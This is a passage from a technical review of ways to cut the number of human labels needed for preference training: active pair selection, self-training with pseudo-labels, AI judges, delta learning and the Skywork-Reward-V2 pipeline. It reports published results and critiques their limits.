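In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why contrast helps DPO. They sample several responses to a prompt and compute how much the predicted preference probability varies across pairs of responses. This variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which produces nearly the same answer every time, and high for "How to hack a computer?", which can produce both refusals and instructions. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times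 the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves this limit. Because the theorem sets only an upper limit, high variance doesn't guarantee a useful update.

In experiments with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better policy than training on the full dataset. The paper describes the labels as human, but an AI model supplied them. Computing the variance required an existing reward model, so the method depends on labels already collected for another purpose.

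### How many labels theory requires

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves with a small example that choosing comparisons at random can fail badly. There are N prompts with two answers each, and two features describe the difference between the answers. The difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), so the better answer has a reward α/2 higher on every prompt.

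A developer who labels T random prompts, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the odd one. The labels then contain information about the first feature only, and the best-fitting weights of the permitted size are α·(1, 0). On the odd prompt, these weights score the better answer α/2 below the worse one. Das and colleagues choose α so that this happens with a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 1,000 labels and 100,000 prompts. With the same α, the model assigns a probability of 99.999% to the wrong answer, so a person who checked only the cases where the model was unsure wouldn't find the error.

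They instead pick the prompt and pair with the largest value of √(xᵀM⁻¹x), which measures uncertainty about the predicted gap. (They add a small constant to the diagonal of M to make it invertible.) After one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the largest value, so the rule picks it by the second label. In general, they prove that the reward lost on the worst prompt after T labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many labels halve it.

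The example shows that random choice can fail, but it doesn't show how often real data have this structure. The remedy works only if the embedding separates the unusual prompt from the others.

Zhao and Jun point out that a rule based on uncertainty alone keeps requesting labels for pairs whose winners are already clear. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on its own feature, and the reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. The number of labels needed to find a pair's winner is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. The uncertainty rule spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of about d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops requesting labels for a pair once its winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

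They call such results instance-dependent, because the number of labels depends on the problem at hand instead of the worst possible one. The central quantity is

ρ* = min over allocations of labels, max over pairs, of xᵀM⁻¹x / (true gap)²

ρ* is high when even the best allocation leaves some pair with a lot of uncertainty relative to its gap. Zhao and Jun give a second, more elaborate algorithm whose label count grows mainly with ρ*. They also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same reliability standard. If no true gap exceeds three points, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, so there is limited room for improvement apart from constants and logarithms. This factor grows quickly as gaps get larger.

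These results assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. They also count a mistake on a near-tie as heavily as any other. A gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one answer. The example uses half of its 200 labels to find out which one, which few developers would want to do.

Zhao and Jun also tested their simpler rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They trained a linear head on fixed embeddings, with 50 labels per round, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out choices than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design improved quickly and then stalled, while the least-confident rule improved slowly at first but nearly caught up. The simpler rule also did best when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, though some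 of the differences were within the margin of error.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these rules on language models. Thirty open models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt in UltraFeedback. The rule being tested then picked two answers per prompt. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average was labelled as preferred. They then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on these pairs.

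The table gives the average scores of the winning and losing answers and the gains over the starting model. The policy gain is an average over four benchmarks. Reward models started from 0.290 on RewardBench 2. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest confidence interval around its predicted probability, so it resembles the variance rule.

| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Policy gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
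|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling found strong answers, as intended, but its pairs trained a worse policy and a worse reward model than random pairs did. The rules that selected pairs with a wide gap between the answers trained much better policies and produced the large saving in labels for policies described earlier. The saving for reward models was much smaller. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from variety than from contrast, which would explain why random pairs work so well for them.

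The table offers some evidence that very difficult pairs harm training. In the pairs from double Thompson sampling, the winner scored only 0.27 points higher on average, and small inconsistencies in the judge could decide many pairs that close. But InfoMax also picked fairly close pairs, with an average difference of 0.51 compared with 0.96 for random pairs, and its reward model did about as well as the one trained on random pairs. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, erratic models, whereas double Thompson sampling picked answers from large recent ones, and a reward model trained only on excellent answers may learn too little about poor ones.

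DeltaUCB's advantage for reward models is less secure than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.339 to 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from their single run with random pairs. The drop is about five standard deviations, too large to be chance variation between seeds. They tuned some settings separately for policies and reward models, so the repeated runs may have used different settings. The policy gain held up better, at 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

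The network that estimated rewards and uncertainty was built on an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, and the label count also leaves out the very large preference dataset that model had already learned from. A team starting without such a model might save fewer labels.

The wide-gap rules also need poor answers to choose from. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the policy trained with DRTS was much worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did nearly as well as all thirty. A developer who samples every response from the current policy, as is common, will usually get a narrower range of quality.

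### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari and colleagues cut the number of labels needed tenfold by changing both how they chose pairs and when they updated the models. The conventional pipeline collects all its labels on responses from the initial policy, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so each new comparison involves responses from the current policy.

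An intermediate version helps to separate the gain from continual updates from the gain from selecting pairs by variance. It uses the same continual updates, but people label a random pair from the 16 responses instead of the pair with the highest variance. This version did much better than the conventional pipeline, and selecting by variance improved the win rate further. Asghari and colleagues show the results as curves and don't report how many labels selection saved on its own, so the tenfold saving applies to the whole system.

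Part of the gain from continual updates depended on a fix unrelated to uncertainty. Earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy's training signal for a pair of responses is the predicted probability that the first one wins, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate, which would have slowed learning.

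The projected thousandfold saving comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger b means the win rate approaches 100% faster. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the conventional one. Small errors in the fit make a large difference to the projection. If the true ratio were 1.8, the same formula would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million labels.

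### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also trained policies on fresh responses, but found little benefit from active selection. It used DPO on four models with up to seven billion parameters. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. AI models, ranging from a small reward model to versions of GPT-5, supplied the labels. The active method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

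Active selection did prevent some failures. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, using a safety reward model called Beaver as the labeller, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. The standard deviation was 15.9 points, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. With active selection, average accuracy hardly changed and the standard deviation was 0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

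Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random pairs to work well, and that modern models need only a little steering. If so, the continual updates in Asghari and colleagues' system may account for much of its saving. But the two studies tested different rules for choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement among 100 heads and trained the policy through a reward model. Oh and colleagues had no reward model of their own and didn't estimate uncertainty about the gap, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from better estimates.

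Gleave and Irving's negative result counts against the least-confident and variance rules, but they had those rules select from only 16 candidates at a time. Shen and colleagues used pools of 20,000, where a good rule could make a much bigger difference.

### Simulated labellers

In most of these experiments a program supplied the labels, which makes it practical to compare many rules but removes some of the difficulties a rule would face with human labellers.

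Asghari and colleagues used a simulator that scores each response, converts the difference between two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws the choice at random with that probability. The reward model assumes exactly this process, so its assumption about label errors is true by construction. The same simulator then judges the final policy. If it scores long lists too highly, a policy that learns to write them will have a higher win rate, and a method that learns this from fewer labels will look more efficient. Shen and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, because ready-made reward models both supplied the labels and defined the correct ranking.

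Melikidze and colleagues tested their models on outside benchmarks, which is a stronger check. But their AI judge agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in one test, and much of the policy gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where another AI judge compares answers. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain is 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random pairs, so DeltaUCB's advantage falls from 0.074 to 0.031.

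They also tried a Skywork reward model as the labeller. It scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. A simulated labeller's benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful its labels will be.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated comparisons between 100 items with random true values, using a form of chess tournament to choose pairs with a high p(1 − p). The tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. But the simulation was far from the real task, because each item took part in dozens of comparisons. In a preference dataset, a response may appear only once, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

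Zhao and Jun, and Gleave and Irving, used recorded human labels, which avoid some of these problems. Zhao and Jun found a gain, but Gleave and Irving did not. Recorded labels also can't show how people would respond to the pairs that a rule selects. For instance, people might answer more carelessly if every pair in a batch were a near-tie.

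## Letting the reward model label its own data

Active selection leaves most of the pool unlabelled, and self-training uses these leftover pairs. The reward model predicts which response people would prefer, and developers train it on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were human labels. Producing pseudo-labels takes only computing time, but nobody checks them.

### Self-training step by step

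A developer first trains a reward model on a small set of human labels. For each unlabelled pair, the model then computes p, the probability that a person would prefer response A to response B. The pseudo-label is the response it favours:

pseudo-label = A if p > 0.5, otherwise B

The developer keeps the pseudo-label only if the model is confident enough:

max(p, 1 − p) ≥ c

Here c is the confidence threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a threshold of 0.8 requires a score gap of about 1.4 points, and a threshold of 0.999 requires 6.9. The developer then trains the model again, this time to minimise

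loss on human labels + λ · loss on kept pseudo-labels

where λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. The new model relabels the pool, and the cycle repeats.

A pseudo-label can't correct the model on the pair it belongs to, because it always agrees with the model's prediction. When a well-calibrated model gives one response a 0.8 probability of being preferred, human labels would agree with it four times in five. Each agreement would widen the score gap with a gradient of 0.2, and each disagreement would narrow it with a gradient of 0.8. These effects cancel, so human labels would leave the gap unchanged on average, while pseudo-labels would always widen it.

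Retraining on its own labels can make the model more accurate only if it generalizes from some pairs to others. Suppose it has learned from human labels to reject answers that contain obvious falsehoods. If such answers to medical questions also tend to leave out side effects, the model can learn through retraining to penalize that omission too, even in answers with no falsehoods. But if the false answers also happen to be short, it can learn through retraining to prefer long ones.

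### Results in robotics and chat

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied self-training to simulated robots. A labeller compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the robot's practice supplies as many unlabelled clips as the researchers want. The confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels were 0.99 and 0.999. With a few hundred labels, the robot succeeded at one difficult manipulation task almost every time, compared with about half the time without the method. Pseudo-labels don't account for the whole gain, because the method also trained the model on cropped clips. The labeller was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so its labels contained no mistakes.

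He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the method to language models. They pooled eight public preference datasets, about 700,000 pairs in total, then hid most of the labels and ran three rounds with a threshold of 0.8. Some of the original labels came from AI models. They also tried the method on PairRM, a small ready-made reward model, using a different pool of pairs and no new labels. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50%, and on its Chat Hard category of trickier conversations.

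| Starting model | Labels | Average before | Average after | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 43.0 |

With self-labelling, Llama3-8B scored 84.2 using a sixteenth of the labels, about two points below the 86.2 it scored when trained on all of them. An ordinary reward model scored 83.7 with a quarter of the labels, so it would need slightly more than a quarter to reach 84.2. Self-labelling therefore cuts the labels needed for that score by a factor of a little over four, rather than sixteen.

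The averages also hide a ten-point drop in PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard. He and colleagues attribute such drops to length, since the better answer tends to be longer in Chat, an easier category, but shorter in Chat Hard. Self-training isn't always the cause of low scores, as Gemma-2B scored only 37.5 on Chat Hard even with all the labels. On safety questions, PairRM's accuracy rose from 40% to 89%, so self-training can do more than make a model surer of what it already predicts.

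As Llama3-8B became more confident, the share of the unlabelled pool that passed the threshold rose from 8% in the first round to 47% in the third, but more than half the pairs never entered training.

### How wrong labels persist

Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 pairs, and 7,000 of them pass the threshold. If 95% of those pseudo-labels are right, 350 are wrong. If the model is right on only 60% of the other 3,000 pairs, 1,200 of their labels are wrong. Dropping those 3,000 pairs removes 77% of the errors and cuts the error rate in the training data from 15.5% to 5%.

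The loss treats the 350 wrong labels as certain, just as it treats human labels, though λ can give all pseudo-labels a lower weight. Training on each one makes the model more confident in its mistake, so these labels will probably pass the threshold again in the next round. A person who reviewed all 3,000 dropped pairs would find none of these errors, because the mislabelled pairs were kept.

A 5% error rate in a reward model's labels can do more harm than the same rate in human labels, because human errors are partly random. If ten labels in a hundred similar comparisons are wrong at random, a model trained on them still learns the right ranking from the other ninety. But a reward model that misjudges that type of comparison may get all hundred wrong in the same way. Its errors can also cluster on one topic, such as drug interactions, and barely affect the average error rate.

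### Confirmation bias

A network trained on its own predictions, or pseudo-labels, also learns its errors, which researchers call confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found that this limited simple self-training in image classifiers. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias is more severe when there are fewer human labels, and most of the damage may happen early in training, when more of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

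Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied the process in language models learning mathematics. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and training rewarded the solutions that reached it. Performance rose at first, then collapsed after the accuracy of the pseudo-labels had fallen steadily. When the researchers used the true answers to remove only the wrong pseudo-labels, training remained stable, which is strong evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

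The policy in this experiment produced both the solutions and the labels, so errors could feed back at every step. A reward model that labels a fixed pool of pairs feeds errors back more slowly, and it is trained again on the original human labels in every round. In He and colleagues' experiments, the gains mostly levelled off after the second round, and no model collapsed.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Pseudo-labels that are accurate overall can therefore be much less accurate on hard problems, where developers most need help.

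### Thresholds and votes

A model's confidence is some guide to its accuracy. In *MILES* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, the pseudo-labels on which a model's repeated answers agreed were more accurate than the full set on every benchmark. The remaining errors did little harm in that study. Removing the confidently wrong examples slightly lowered the trained model's accuracy, probably because fewer examples were left.

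Raising the confidence threshold does not always help, however. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used confident pseudo-labels to learn how much to weight each noisy preference label. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the policy's win rate in five of six settings, in one case from 62% to 51%. A higher threshold leaves fewer examples and can't remove the most confident mistakes. The 20-point errors on the original RewardBench would have passed even SURF's threshold of 0.999.

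Other methods check whether predictions are stable. *LEASE* (2024) requires low model uncertainty as well as high confidence, which helps only where the uncertainty estimate is good. *ConsistRM* (2026) compares a pair's current pseudo-label with those from earlier rounds and gives the pair a neutral label if the labels conflict. This filters out predictions that keep changing, but not mistakes that are repeated in every round.

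In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) combined several defences in a much larger system. They trained a reward model on a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training with half a million unlabelled pairs each. They took a majority vote over several predictions for each pair, applied a confidence threshold, and finished by training on human-annotated data. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, compared with 79.2 for a similar model trained on the same labels.

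Some of that gain came from the system also learning to write reasons for its choices, and accuracy improved most over the first 1.5 million training examples, a million of which had labels. A separate model receives each pair with its pseudo-label and writes a justification for that label, so a wrong label leads to a justification for the wrong response. The filters check whether the justification is specific to the pair and properly formatted, but not whether it is true.

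*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows why voting can't solve the problem. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time with 15 samples and 98% of the time with 101. More votes reduce the role of chance and make the model's usual mistake look more certain. Without outside information, one generally can't tell a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one.

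### Calibration and fresh starts

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to build reward models for individual users, who may each supply only a few dozen labels. The unlabelled data are single responses instead of pairs, so the model has to predict whether the user would like each one.

Using a single cut-off to label responses as good or bad requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which ordinary training doesn't provide. The two responses to one prompt might score 101 and 100, and those to another 1 and 0. Both rankings can be correct, but a cut-off between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. PerSPL centres each labelled pair's scores on zero with a penalty like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used for ensembles. Both pairs in this example would then score 0.5 and −0.5.

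PerSPL then converts scores into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It takes all the responses in a user's labelled pairs, marks the chosen ones 1 and the rejected ones 0, and fits the curve f to their scores. With a threshold of 0.8, a new response with score r counts as good if f(r) is above 0.8 and bad if f(r) is below 0.2. PerSPL drops the rest.

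This calibration uses only labelled examples, so wrong pseudo-labels can't distort the curve directly. They can still distort the scores, because the reward model trains on them. The model has also just trained on the labelled examples, so it will usually separate them better than new responses, and the curve may overstate its confidence. With 25 labelled pairs, the curve has only 50 points, too few to reveal a problem with a rare topic.

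Between rounds, PerSPL replaces the trained weights with random ones. He et al. similarly restarted every round from the original language model, mainly to avoid overfitting. Restarting prevents a model from carrying over weights that already fit the wrong labels. But the old model selected the new model's training data, so its mistakes can return through the pseudo-labels. PerSPL's backbone, which comes from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, also stays the same after each restart, so any differences its embeddings miss are missed in every round.

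Xu and colleagues tested the centring penalty and the unlabelled data separately on two datasets, ratings from HelpSteer2 and summary comparisons from Reddit. The table shows accuracy for users who took part in the main training.

| Training | HelpSteer2 | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Labels and unlabelled responses, no centring | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Labels and unlabelled responses, with centring | 71.6 | 70.9 |

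Without centring, the scores weren't comparable, and unlabelled data made the reward model worse by up to 6.5 points despite a confidence threshold, calibration on labelled examples and fresh starts. With centring, unlabelled data added 0.5 to 1.8 points in every setting. Centring also raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2, but made no clear difference on Reddit.

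Self-training helps less when the unlabelled responses come from different AI models than the labelled ones. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, it added 3.2 points when the responses came from the same models and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

### Mixing in human labels

True labels can break the loop, but only if they are given to the right cases. *When Self-Belief Misleads* replaced pseudo-labels with true answers on 20% of the problems and compared several ways of choosing those problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with four and eight billion parameters.

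| Problems with true answers | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| A random 20% | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| The 20% with the most scattered answers | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% chosen by trained classifiers | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels barely helped when they went to random problems or to the problems on which the model's answers disagreed most. This is probably because both methods leave uncorrected many problems on which a clear majority of the model's answers agree on the same wrong answer. Both methods did better when the researchers trained on the true labels alone and discarded the pseudo-labels.

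The successful method, CARE, uses two small classifiers trained on the true answers collected so far. One estimates whether a majority answer is right, based on the model's internal activations, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. The other estimates how much a correction would change the training signal. For these two language models, CARE kept pseudo-labels for the 25% of problems where they looked most reliable, requested true answers for 20%, and discarded the other 55%.

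CARE even beat a method that used the true answers to find the most harmful errors but kept all the other pseudo-labels. Discarding unreliable labels therefore seems to matter as much as correcting them. This is easier in mathematics than it would be in chat, because each problem has a definite answer that a classifier can learn from.

### New training pairs from old embeddings

Another way to get more training data from a small dataset is to keep the human labels and alter the responses. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, which alters the responses' embeddings rather than writing new text. LENS trains a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding into a short code and then reconstructs it. Adding a little random noise to the code before reconstruction gives a slightly different embedding. LENS then pairs variants of the preferred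 response with variants of the rejected one and gives each new pair the original label.

One experiment started with 1,000 labelled pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness and expanded the dataset eightfold. The resulting reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the picks. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating new responses as text and having an existing reward model label them gave 1.93. Self-labelling methods did worse. The score reached 1.77 when the language model judged its own responses, and fell from 1.49 to 1.32 when responses were ranked by the probability the model assigned them.

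These scores come from another reward model, so they don't show whether people would prefer the chosen responses. Tao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the inherited labels can go wrong:

new score gap ≥ original score gap − noise error − reconstruction error

These gaps are the ones the best possible reward model of this type would give. If the original gap is 3 points and the two errors add up to 1, the new gap is at least 2, so the label remains correct. If the original gap is 0.5, the new gap could be as low as −0.5 with the same errors, so the label may be wrong. The guarantee is therefore weakest for close comparisons, and it doesn't cover differences that the embeddings leave out.

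A wrong label on an original pair passes to every pair made from it. People could find the mistake by rereading the original, but they can't check the new pairs directly, because those exist only as lists of numbers.

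## Labels from other AI models

A label from a separate AI model can correct a reward model's mistakes because it can disagree with that model, whereas a pseudo-label always agrees with the reward model that assigned it. Labels from a separate model cost a cent or two per example, about a hundredth as much as a person's. But the separate model also makes mistakes, often the same ones as the reward model.

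### How an AI judge makes a label

Most AI judges are ordinary language models following a written instruction. Some developers give the judge a prompt, two responses and some principles, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful response, and the judge picks the better one. Others have the judge grade each response separately against a rubric, and the response with the higher total wins. Melikidze and colleagues used grades, which suit large pools of responses because ranking thirty responses takes only thirty grades, while comparing every pair takes 435 comparisons.

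Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B, an open language model, compare the two responses in each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and used the majority verdict as the label. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair of helpfulness responses matched the majority. Each vote cost about 0.03 cents, and the votes accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the whole set of about 105,000 pairs.

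Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper made the approach widely known in 2022. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. A year later, Google researchers working on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) reported that AI labels worked about as well as human ones for summaries and dialogue. For the UltraFeedback dataset, also from 2023, GPT-4 graded several responses to each prompt. Many open models have since been trained on this dataset.

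Recent open projects differ widely in their use of human and AI labels, according to published accounts. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference uses only human labels. For Tülu 3, a family of open models from late 2024, GPT-4o graded responses to 271,000 prompts for about $10,000, and OLMo 2's developers built their data in nearly the same way. Skywork-Reward-V2 combines human and AI judges. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 (both 2025) used delta learning, which needs neither human nor AI judges.

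### Delta learning

In delta learning, the developer generates one response with a larger model and one with a smaller model, and records the larger model's response as preferred without anyone reading either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this works even when both responses are worse than the policy's own, because preference training teaches the policy the direction of the difference between the two responses.

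They first showed this with a trivial quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The experiment is good evidence that the difference alone can drive learning, and it also shows that the model may go far past anything in the data.

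A realistic test started with Tülu 3 before its preference training and used the same prompts, but replaced the GPT-4o labels with pairs from small Qwen 2.5 models. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
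| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Responses from the 3B and 1.5B models served as the winners in useful pairs, even though the 3B model is no better than the starting model overall and the 1.5B model is much worse. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, so about one label in five was wrong by GPT-4o's standard. Correcting those labels did not improve results on average.

Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a list of weights, and its quality α is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones, so a perfect model has α = 1. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. With α₀, α_c and α_r for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, the student improves if

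(α_c − α_r)·(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8 and the teachers have only 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so training helps as long as the overlap is below 0.09. When there are thousands of weights, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so the condition nearly always holds. It can fail if the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse teacher doesn't.

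Delta learning also failed in practice with some pairs of strong models. When Geng and colleagues paired the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, training made the policy worse. Across 21 pairings, results improved as the quality gap widened, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale.

The method is much less suitable for reward models. In ActiveUltraFeedback, delta pairs gave the best policies under DPO but the worst reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward models to a lack of variety, since the winner always came from one Qwen model and the loser always from another. A reward model can fit such data perfectly by learning to recognise which of the two wrote a response, which helps little in choosing between four responses of similar style. The policy result also depended heavily on AlpacaEval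 2, the benchmark scored by an AI judge. Without it, the average gain was 0.077 for delta pairs and 0.083 for DRTS.

The two groups also got different results with other training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues found that delta pairs did much worse with SimPO, a relative of DPO, whereas Geng and colleagues report that they still worked. The studies used different Qwen models, so the choice of model pair may matter more than either result suggests.

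A delta label contains no information about the particular responses. If the small model gives the right drug dose and the large one doesn't, the label is wrong but looks like all the others, and there is no confidence score to flag it for human review.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues took existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used people to improve the AI judges that checked the pairs. The first of the project's two stages covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

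In each round, people verified some pairs, which the project calls gold, and AI judges labelled others, which it calls silver. The developers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched the unverified pool for pairs resembling those that the reward model found difficult. With p as the probability it gave to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs they fetched was

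k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8·(1 − p), rounded up

A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a correct one at p = 0.6 brought in four, and a correct one at p = 0.95 brought in one. Unlike active selection by model uncertainty, this method brings in as many new examples for a confident error on a gold pair as for a narrow miss, because a person's label has already shown that the prediction is wrong. The search can't find kinds of error for which there is no gold pair.

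Several AI judges then labelled the new pairs. Each judge's prompt included similar gold pairs with their human labels as worked examples. The developers took a majority vote over each judge's repeated answers, combined the results across judges, and began the next round.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.5, the pair stayed in the dataset without further checks. The AI judges decided the others. The developers also trained a separate reward model on gold pairs only. They kept a pair if its recorded label matched that model's prediction and agreed with either the AI judges or the main reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without any new labelling.

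The first of these filters misses errors that the reward model shares with the original judge. Much public preference data already has AI labels. If the original judge preferred a wrong answer because it was longer, and the reward model has learned the same preference, the two agree and the filter keeps the wrong label.

The pipeline kept 26 million of its 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on those pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Liu and colleagues then added rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, which raised the average to 88.6. They did not check the reversed labels by hand, and say that some may be wrong.

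Tests on the first round show how much the human labels contributed. Filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the starting reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points over AI labelling without them. In a separate test on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model.

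But the "human" labels here came from people with a lot of help. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. For code, the protocol was to have an AI model run the program. An unaided person's label was therefore only slightly more useful than an AI judge's, and most of the benefit came from checking facts.

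Liu and colleagues say they could not afford to use the latest reasoning models as judges at scale. The 0.1-point gain comes from the judges they had in 2025, and better judges would probably produce a larger gain.

### What a fixed budget buys

AI labels are so much cheaper than human labels that it makes more practical sense to compare them at equal cost than in equal numbers, as Banerjee and colleagues did. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO, on data budgets of $100 to $1,000, and also tried $13,000 of human data. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

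Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell, in one case from 0.876 to 0.794 as the budget rose to $1,000. Results with human data from HelpSteer3 improved slowly but kept improving, and at $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models.

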